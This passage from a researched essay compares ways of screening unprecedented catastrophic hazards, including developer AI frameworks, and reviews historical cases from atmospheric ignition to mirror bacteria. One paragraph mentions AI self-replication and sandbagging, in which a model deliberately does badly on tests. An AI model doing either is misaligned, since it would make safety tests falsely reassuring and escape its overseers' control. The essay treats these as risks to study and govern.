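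Screening by exposure also flags many harmless chemicals. MacLeod and colleagues consider predicting unknown effects the hardest part of the problem. They recommend using persistence and spread to set priorities, while other scientists monitor the Earth's vital processes for unexplained changes. The screen can also miss a chemical that breaks down quickly but that people release constantly, such as a common medicine in rivers.

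The same reasoning applies beyond chemicals. An organism that reproduces in the wild has no half-life, because its numbers can grow after the release ends. Biologists can ask whether it would persist and spread before they know whether it would cause disease.

### Origin, scaling and the last survivors

Persistence and spread are less useful for war or an asteroid impact. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, propose a more general scheme. Events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, they point out, and most pose essentially no risk of extinction because something stops them. People may prevent the event, respond before it becomes global, or survive it in sufficient numbers to recover. A candidate for extinction therefore needs a way past each of these defences:

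- **An origin.** The cause may be natural. It may be a small group of people who do not foresee the harm, who foresee it and have an accident, or who intend it. Or it may be a very large number of people, who don't know about the damage, cannot agree to stop, or are fighting one another.
- **A way to scale up.** The harm may be huge from the start, multiply in a single step, or grow in many small steps as an epidemic does.
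- **A way to reach the last survivors.** It may be present everywhere, travel with people wherever they go, or involve someone who deliberately hunts down survivors. It may also work indirectly, by ruining the environment or by destroying an ability that people need in the long run.

An asteroid impact that darkens the sky has a natural origin, is huge from the start, and eventually makes the Earth unable to grow food. A virus released by terrorists has a malicious origin and spreads step by step as its victims travel, but it would still have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated communities. A leak from a chemical plant usually has no way to scale up, so it is screened out.

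Analysts can do this sorting without numbers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give a formula for the probability of extinction:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values of 10%, 10% and 1%, the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, but that of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100.

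That difference matters when the threshold is a billion deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage would cause extinction, so analysts who required a hazard to be able to kill the last survivors might reject all three. To find hazards that could kill a billion people, analysts should require only an origin and a way to scale up. They should use the final stage, killing the last survivors, only to rank the candidates that remain.

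The scheme can also miss disasters that need two causes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway. A terrorist bombing at another airport had diverted so many planes there that they blocked the usual taxi route, which would have kept the two aircraft apart. Anyone who had assessed the bomb and the runway separately would not have foreseen the collision. Similarly, a regional war that could never kill a billion people by itself might leave countries unable to cooperate against a pandemic.

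### Which AI risks developers track

AI companies use narrower filters to decide which dangerous abilities to test for in their models. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has five criteria for a "tracked" risk:

- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the AI capability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
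- severe: the harm could include the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: people could not cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the harm arrives at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

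The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU's market or society, and that impact can spread at scale. Speed, irreversibility, chain reactions and the power of a few people to trigger the harm are further reasons to include a risk. Developers who sign must always assess four risks and look for others. The four are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

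Like California's SB 53, both documents set their thresholds far below a billion deaths, so a risk that meets them still needs an explanation of how it could cause that many deaths.

### The screens compared

| Screen | What it requires | Does it need a probability? | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German council | A rating on eight criteria, with an extreme on at least one | A rating, but "uncertain" is allowed | Real dangers that officials mistake for a Medusa |
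| Persson, MacLeod and colleagues | An unknown effect on a vital Earth process, late discovery and poor reversibility; in practice, persistence and spread | No | Short-lived chemicals in constant use; sudden harms such as war |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | An origin, a way to scale up and a way to reach the last survivors | No, although the formula uses three | Hazards that kill billions but leave survivors; combinations of smaller hazards |
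| OpenAI | A plausible, measurable, severe, new, and sudden or irreparable harm | No | Hazards with no test; harms that build up slowly |
| EU Code of Practice | A link to advanced capabilities, significant impact and spread at scale | Not to identify a risk, but developers must estimate one later | Dangers from simpler AI systems |

These screens all rely on features that people can discuss before any harm has happened. None needs a numerical probability at the start, which is sensible because the probability is often the least certain thing about a new hazard. Hansson's criteria of novelty, unlimited spread and interference with complex systems work the same way, and several of the screens share his concern with irreversible effects.

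### When a hazard cannot be measured

OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable is the most questionable criterion in the table, though there is good reason for it. The company promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, and that promise means little if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. Without some limit, critics could also keep adding fears to the list.

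But a hazard can be hard to measure because it is new, because the only complete test would be the disaster itself, or because nobody has paid for a test, and none of these makes it less dangerous. The rule also gives developers an incentive not to build tests, since they never have to track a risk they haven't built a test for.

OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping a second list of "research categories", which could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracked risks. The 2025 list includes an AI's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The company says it will work on threat models and tests for these categories, but they don't trigger the safeguards that tracked risks do. This is awkward in the case of sandbagging, because a model that did it successfully would also make the tests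 for tracked risks falsely reassuring.

Under the EU Code, a developer first identifies a risk and then defines measurable levels for it. For risks other than the four on the fixed list, the developer may use different criteria if measurable levels are unsuitable. This allows unmeasured risks to remain under consideration, but it also gives the developer more freedom to decide what is acceptable.

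Another solution, as in the chemical screen, is to measure something that would have to be true for the catastrophe to happen. Chemists can measure how long a gas lasts in the atmosphere even when its effects there are unknown. OpenAI's capability tests are also indirect, but under its criterion they must "closely track" the potential for harm. A looser link would be enough for a first screening. Measurability is a reasonable condition for an automatic response but a bad one for deciding what to study, because hazards without a test are often the ones that most need research.

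### National risk registers

Many governments keep a register of emergencies they should prepare for, and these registers usually require a probability for each one. For Britain's 2023 *National Risk Register*, officials described a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version after discounting highly unlikely ones. They then estimated the chance of that scenario occurring within five years, or within two for deliberate attacks, and scored its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

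This method is poorly suited to unprecedented events. The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, so a 1 in 600 chance and a 1 in 6 million chance get the same score. The highest impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths in Britain, so a catastrophe that killed one in eight people there, more than eight million, would score no higher than one that killed just over 1,000. Officials may also discount the most extreme version of a hazard before they score it. The 2023 register treated AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that it discussed separately and did not score.

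The reasonable worst case can also depend too heavily on the last few events. The 2017 register listed pandemic influenza as a very large danger, but it listed new infectious diseases separately, with a worst case of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. That was a fair estimate of what a disease like SARS, which spread to about 30 countries in 2003, might have done in Britain. COVID-19, caused by a related virus, killed more than 200,000 people there.

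The United States has tried assessing the largest risks separately. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess several named hazards, including nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, as well as threats from emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covered six hazards, and AI was the only emerging technology with its own category. The law's wording allows others to be included, but somebody has to propose them, and the law requires a new assessment only every ten years.

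## What happened to earlier candidates?

We can test the features that screens rely on by looking at old candidates whose outcomes we now know, such as polywater. The four cases below also began with a warning from someone who knew the subject. Scientists ruled out two of the dangers, confirmed one, and set the last aside because they had nothing to test.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer and a group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller pointed out that a nuclear explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. If that heat fused nitrogen nuclei in the air, the energy released might fuse more, and the reaction might spread around the world. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

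Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton, who later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton considered the danger one of the main arguments for giving the bomb's designers a separate site. The physicist Hans Bethe was less worried. He "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

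Further calculations soon convinced Teller too, but they relied on theory because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists still had no measurement when they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945. That October, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

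Bethe (1946) explained the case for safety to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air to about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at that temperature, the most important fusion reactions take millions of years, at least 10^14 times too slow for an explosion. He added that the calculation extended well-tested theory to lower energies, where surprises are less likely than at higher ones. He still wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before they tested any improved bomb.

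Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed a secret report in August 1946, more than a year after Trinity. Their argument was roughly this:

1. Burning can spread only if newly heated air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.
2. To exaggerate the gain, assume that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide, and that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that the likeliest reaction could provide.
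3. Hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
4. Divide the loss by the gain to get a "safety factor". If it is above 1, the burning dies out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it fell as the air got hotter. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's abstract, which calls this decline the only disquieting feature and gives a lowest value of about 1.6.

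The margin of 1.6 applies at about 100 billion degrees, roughly 100,000 times the temperature Bethe estimated for air near a bomb. To heat a large enough ball of air, about 57 metres in radius, to that temperature, a bomb would have had to split more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium completely. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude some more complicated way for the air to burn, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

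In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data was wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei proved less likely to fuse than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

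### The "three in a million" figure

The novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, wrote in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Her article is the source of the three-in-a-million figure that popular accounts often give as the physicists' estimate. Nautilus treats it as Compton's threshold for going ahead. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

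In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley used Buck's figure of three in a million to warn that nuclear tests might still ignite the atmosphere. Bethe replied that this was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The 1946 report compares energy losses with gains and never estimates a probability, so it doesn't support Buck's figure or any other. The figure is best read as one man's recollection, 14 years later, of how much risk he would have accepted.

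Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He suggests an independent second analysis and a "red team" to argue against going ahead, much like Calogero's proposal for colliders. He also cites the Castle Bravo miscalculation, but that bomb was only about three times as powerful as predicted, whereas an error large enough to ignite the air would have had to overcome Bethe's factor of 10^14. Ord is still right about the procedure, since nobody outside the project could have known in July 1945 how large the margin was.

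### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the altered bacteria might spread and give people cancer, and he telephoned Berg to object. Mertz dropped the experiment, as Yi (2025) describes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Pollack and a colleague also drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it, according to Pollack and Cobb (2022) in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

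The evidence on whether SV40 was dangerous was mixed. It could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. But Fredrickson (1991) notes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that it had contaminated early polio vaccines, so many people had already been exposed to it. Nobody knew how bacteria carrying its genes would behave.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) say that everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. Only four or five voted against, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen,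 one of the inventors of the recombinant DNA technique.

In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued rules requiring stricter laboratories for riskier experiments and, for some, weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. A speaker quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) pointed out that the NIH had admitted in the rules that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". Critics doubted that the precautions were adequate. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that neither molecular biologists nor anyone else knew enough to guess at the wider ecological dangers.

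Researchers then tested the weakest points in the feared chain of events. The British bacteriologists E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith had volunteers swallow *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and found that it disappeared from the gut within days. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

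The NIH also ran experiments designed to make the feared outcome as likely as possible. Time's *Doomsday* described plans for "worst case" tests with animal tumour viruses in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire. A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, and put its complete set of genes into *E. coli*. Mice that were fed or injected with the living bacteria did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the genes, such as two joined copies carried by a virus that attacks bacteria, could infect mice after injection, but far less readily than polyoma itself. Bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes were therefore much less dangerous than the natural virus, which laboratories already handled.

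The NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and revised them about every three months after that. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most were no longer regulated. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed. By the rule of three, if a million experiments caused no harm, the risk of each is below about three in a million. That estimate covers only the kinds of experiments people have done, and the later mousepox experiments showed that not every genetic alteration is safe.

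Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the rules, warns against using this record to judge the people at Asilomar, who didn't have it. Their caution delayed some experiments by about seven months and led to almost four years of strict rules. That seems a small sacrifice for checking whether a common gut bacterium could spread cancer.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

The stability that made CFCs seem safe in the 1930s also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroyed them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found one of them in the air wherever he looked, even over the open Atlantic. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would go. In *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that it would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break it apart and release chlorine atoms. Each atom would then go through a cycle:

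Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine (Cl) destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃) in the first reaction and is freed in the second to destroy another. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Ozone blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so less ozone would mean more skin cancer and more damage to crops and sea life.

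Other scientists could check much of this within a few years. Balloon measurements showed that CFCs became scarcer with height in the stratosphere, as expected if sunlight was breaking them apart, and instruments detected chlorine monoxide there. The amount of damage was much harder to calculate. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone. Its later estimates were about 16% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984.

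The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. Manufacturers argued that the science was too uncertain to justify further restrictions, and the falling estimates weakened the case for them.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss too, but its data processing had flagged such low values as possible errors. No model had predicted the hole, because the models covered reactions between gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles. In the polar winter, those surfaces convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed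 this explanation in 1986. In 1987, instruments on research aircraft flown into the hole measured a sharp drop in ozone where chlorine monoxide rose.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about two weeks before the scientists announced the aircraft results. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, which later amendments phased out. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2009, a NASA-led team calculated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC use had kept growing.

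Scientists therefore confirmed the hazard, but nobody has shown that it would have become a global catastrophe in the sense used here. To kill a billion people, the extra ultraviolet light would probably have had to cause widespread crop failure. The outcome also depended partly on luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead, the world might have had a year-round, worldwide ozone hole in the 1970s, before anyone knew how to explain it.

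### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning molecules. He warned that tough, omnivorous assemblers might escape, outcompete natural bacteria and turn living things into more assemblers, which people came to call "grey goo". He calculated that if each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds and the material did not run out, a single one would become about 68 billion in ten hours, and together they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

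The doubling calculation holds only if the machine exists and can find energy and suitable materials wherever it goes. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no assembler could work as Drexler described, because its "fingers" would be too thick and sticky to position individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules. In 2000, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed the machines could work and calculated how fast they could spread. He found that rapid copying would release enough heat for people to detect. Machines that copied themselves slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world, which might leave time to respond but would not in itself prevent the catastrophe.

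The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. The two bodies were more concerned about the tiny loose particles that companies were already making, since some might be toxic, and they recommended keeping them out of the environment until more was known.

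Drexler revised his view that year in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, an article written with Chris Phoenix. They argued that a nanotechnology factory would not need free-moving machines that could feed and copy themselves. Its parts could stay fixed in place and depend on outside supplies, like the machinery in any other factory. A runaway replicator was therefore very unlikely to arise by accident, because somebody would have to set out to build one and solve many difficult problems. They did not claim that building one was impossible, but they thought other uses of the technology, such as new weapons, were a more pressing danger.

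In the meantime, governments had little to regulate. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published voluntary guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the wild. Nobody has built such a replicator.

### What separated the confirmed danger from the others

| Candidate | Who checked it, and how | What changed the assessment | What people did meanwhile | Outcome |
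|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Weapons physicists, by calculation and later with an accelerator | Air loses heat faster than fusion could supply it | Continued in secret and tested the bomb | Ruled out |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, with volunteers and animals | The standard bacterium survived poorly and did not infect mice with tumour-virus genes | Paused some experiments, then set strict rules | Ruled out for ordinary experiments |
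| CFCs | Atmospheric chemists, with balloons, ground stations, satellites and aircraft | The Antarctic ozone hole, and chlorine measurements inside it | A few countries banned most spray cans | Confirmed |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Engineers and chemists, by argument | Factories would not need free-moving replicators | Wrote voluntary guidelines | Set aside, untested |

Having a quantified mechanism did not distinguish the confirmed danger from the dismissed ones. Teller's fear was at least as easy to put into equations as Molina and Rowland's, and scientists used those equations to rule it out. Numbers were valuable because scientists could use them to work out what to measure and how large an error would have to be to change the answer. Even Drexler's warning included a calculation, but its inputs were for a machine that nobody knew how to build.

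Researchers could confirm or refute a candidate when they had accessible tests. Chemists could look for CFCs and chlorine in the air, and biologists could feed bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory. Both groups tested separate steps of the mechanism without risking the whole catastrophe. Physicists could have done the same for atmospheric ignition, but they measured the crucial reaction only after the first bomb had exploded. The debate over nanomachines ended without a comparable test, so "set aside" describes the result better than "refuted".

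Physical and biological limits came closest to separating ozone depletion, the confirmed danger, from the other candidates. Heat loss would have stopped a nuclear fire, and the poor survival of K-12 made an epidemic of altered bacteria very unlikely. Critics of the ozone theory looked for a comparable limit, such as a process that destroyed CFCs in the lower atmosphere, but found none strong enough. Heat would slow the spread of nanomachines but might not stop it. Experts screening a new candidate should therefore ask what would stop the process and whether anyone has measured that limit.

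The ozone case also shows that reassuring models can be wrong. The models had the basic chemistry right, and their estimates of the damage were falling just before the hole appeared. But they left out a process and so greatly underestimated the ozone loss over Antarctica. Farman's team discovered the problem because the British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs.

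### How far the lesson extends

Four cases are too few to show how often warnings are correct. These four are also famous, and historians tend to write about warnings that caused a dramatic dispute or led to a treaty. If a scientist has a frightening idea, checks it in an afternoon and finds a mistake, there is usually no record of it. There is also no record of dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

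A catastrophe that people prevent can also look like a false alarm. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole might never have formed, and Molina and Rowland's warning might now seem exaggerated. Someone could similarly argue that strict rules on recombinant DNA research prevented an epidemic. That is hard to believe for ordinary experiments, because researchers have done millions of them without causing an epidemic since the rules were relaxed. It is more plausible for the few experiments that still require strict containment.

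Finally, the table could contain only false alarms and disasters that people survived, because nobody would be left to record a human extinction. Because of this observation selection, surviving the Trinity test is only weak evidence that Teller's fear was unfounded. The best evidence comes from the Oak Ridge measurements and the physics of heat loss.

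## How did mirror bacteria become a serious candidate?

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so events have not yet shown who was right about it. But the change in scientists' assessment is recent and well documented. In 2019 a group of biologists thought mirror bacteria would be excellent to build. By the end of 2024, though no accident had happened, an argument had persuaded some of them to ask the world never to build them.

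### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts in the same order, but a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property that chemists call chirality. The two forms behave alike until they meet another handed molecule. Zadeh (2026), in *The Doomsday Organism*, gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one form and caraway in the other. Mirror-image glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, because our enzymes cannot process it, as the molecular biologist Ting Zhu (2025) points out in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*

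Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. On its own it would work just like an ordinary bacterium, because its parts would still fit one another, but they would fit badly with the molecules of other living things. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution cannot produce such an organism, because it proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once. A mirror bacterium would therefore almost certainly exist only if somebody built it.

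Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may become long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped that mirror bacteria could one day manufacture these molecules.

### From a favourite project to a warning

The first warning came in 1992, after chemists had made the first mirror-image protein. Two scientists wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", as Ireland (2026) recalls in *Danger in the mirror*. Few people followed up on the warning because such organisms seemed a very distant prospect.

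In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to find bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria became a leading proposal, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). "Everybody thought this was cool," said John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. (*Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (The Scientist, 2025) dates the workshop to 2018 and quotes a participant who remembered 80 or 90 people.) The foundation then awarded about $4 million to a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Glass later noticed that the workshop had included no immunologists or infectious disease specialists.

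The private doubts began at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Somebody there suggested looking at mirror life, and in 2019 the organization began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity, including this question. Esvelt grew worried, but he was not an expert in all the fields involved. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not find a mistake either. He asked leading ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists, and the problem was new to all of them.

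Through late 2023 and early 2024, Relman, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and a group of other researchers asked specialists to refute the hypothesis that mirror life would be an existential threat. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that immune cells have to detect an invader before the body makes any antibodies. Adamala and Glass also became convinced of the threat, and Glass said the discussions made him feel ill.

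In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had initially been sceptical, and that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe.

This was a much more open inquiry than the one into atmospheric ignition. Some of those who signed were giving up their own research goals, which strengthens the warning. But they had worked through the same argument together, and specialists who stayed unconvinced would not have signed. A funder that looks for catastrophic risks paid for part of the early inquiry and now helps to pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that continues the discussion. This may explain why somebody asked the question, but not why the immunologists and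 ecologists could not answer it.

### Could anyone build one?

The argument for a catastrophe has several steps, and the first is that somebody could make a mirror bacterium. Laboratories have made working mirror molecules, including enzymes, but going from those to a whole organism is extrapolation, since biologists have not yet built even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major advances. Other estimates are as long as 30 years.

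Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, thinks creating a mirror bacterium is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". A cell has hundreds to thousands of components, many of them not fully described, and all of them would have to come together correctly. His group needed nearly four years to make one large fragment of a mirror protein. He argues that if such a distant possibility justified a moratorium on basic research, biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science would all need precautionary rules too.

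Zhu is a good witness to the difficulty because he has spent years on a small part of it. But his argument is mostly about the date. A mirror bacterium that took 60 years to build would be no safer than one that took 15. The distance matters more for the quality of the evidence, since nobody can study the whole organism and every later link has to rest on its parts or on comparisons with natural bacteria. Michael Kay, one of the 38, accepted this when he said that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity?*

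### Could it feed itself outside a laboratory?

Much of the food in nature is handed, and a mirror bacterium could not use most of it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and experiments show that many ordinary bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on these alone. By symmetry, their mirror versions should grow equally well on them. This inference is one of the safest in the chain. Adamala and colleagues add that many natural environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow.

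Bacteria grow much more easily in a flask than in soil full of competitors. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". He later asked Zadeh to imagine people transported to a world in which every molecule was reversed, and said they would do badly. He thinks supporters of a moratorium have not examined this problem deeply enough.

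Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, agrees that mirror bacteria would grow slowly, but says a population still increases if its bacteria reproduce faster than they die. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mirror population adds 10% a day by dividing. If it loses 2% a day, it grows by about 8% a day and doubles roughly every nine days. After a year it would be more than a trillion times as large, if the food lasted. If hunger and decay killed 12% a day instead, less than a thousandth of the population would be left after a year.

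Oehm is right that slow growth is no protection in itself, and Ellington may be right that starvation would decide the outcome, but this depends on rates that nobody has measured. Speakers at a September 2025 workshop in Washington listed survival in natural environments among the open questions, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

### Would immune systems and predators fail?

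Immune cells recognise many invaders using receptors that fit molecules of a particular handedness. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues infer that a whole mirror bacterium would escape many of these defences. Bacteria regularly get through gaps in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body usually clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host, even without the adaptations that most pathogens need.

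The best scientific objection is that evidence from single molecules may not apply to a whole cell. Bacteria also carry glycans, complex sugars whose handedness varies more in nature than proteins' does, and the immune system can recognise both forms. Zhu therefore suggests that a mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its proteins would alone. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), the biochemist David Perrin says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies.

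These objections are more useful than general doubts because laboratories can test them with harmless molecules. But they would refute the argument only if the immune response were strong enough to clear a growing infection, since an immune system can detect bacteria and still fail to stop them.

The evidence that mirror bacteria would escape predators is stronger for some predators than for others. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, are among their main killers. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Szostak said he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist all normal phages. He has good grounds for this, because a phage needs its host's machinery to copy and read its genes, and mirror machinery could not read them. The case is less certain for protists, the single-celled hunters that swallow bacteria whole. Glass thinks that larger predators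 such as worms and plankton might eat mirror bacteria without being able to digest them, but nobody has shown how often that would happen or whether swallowing alone would keep the bacteria's numbers down.

### Could it spread, and could anyone stop it?

Worldwide spread is the most speculative part of the argument. Adamala and colleagues argue by analogy with invasive species that flourish where they have few enemies. Animals could carry the bacteria between habitats, and a lasting population in soil or water could infect people, livestock and crops repeatedly. Adamala has also suggested that crop yields would fall, so some people might die of hunger. No experiment has tested any of this at ecosystem scale, and Ellington's point about competition would apply in every new habitat.

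The 38 wrote in *Science* that mirror bacteria "would likely" evade many immune mechanisms. They were more cautious about lethal infections, the step that would have to cause a billion deaths, and wrote only that they "cannot rule out" such infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not estimate how many people would die.

WHO expects that only a few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, since most depend on the handedness of their target. Ireland reports that computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also suggest this. Perrin is more optimistic. He says that several common antibiotics do not rely on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily.

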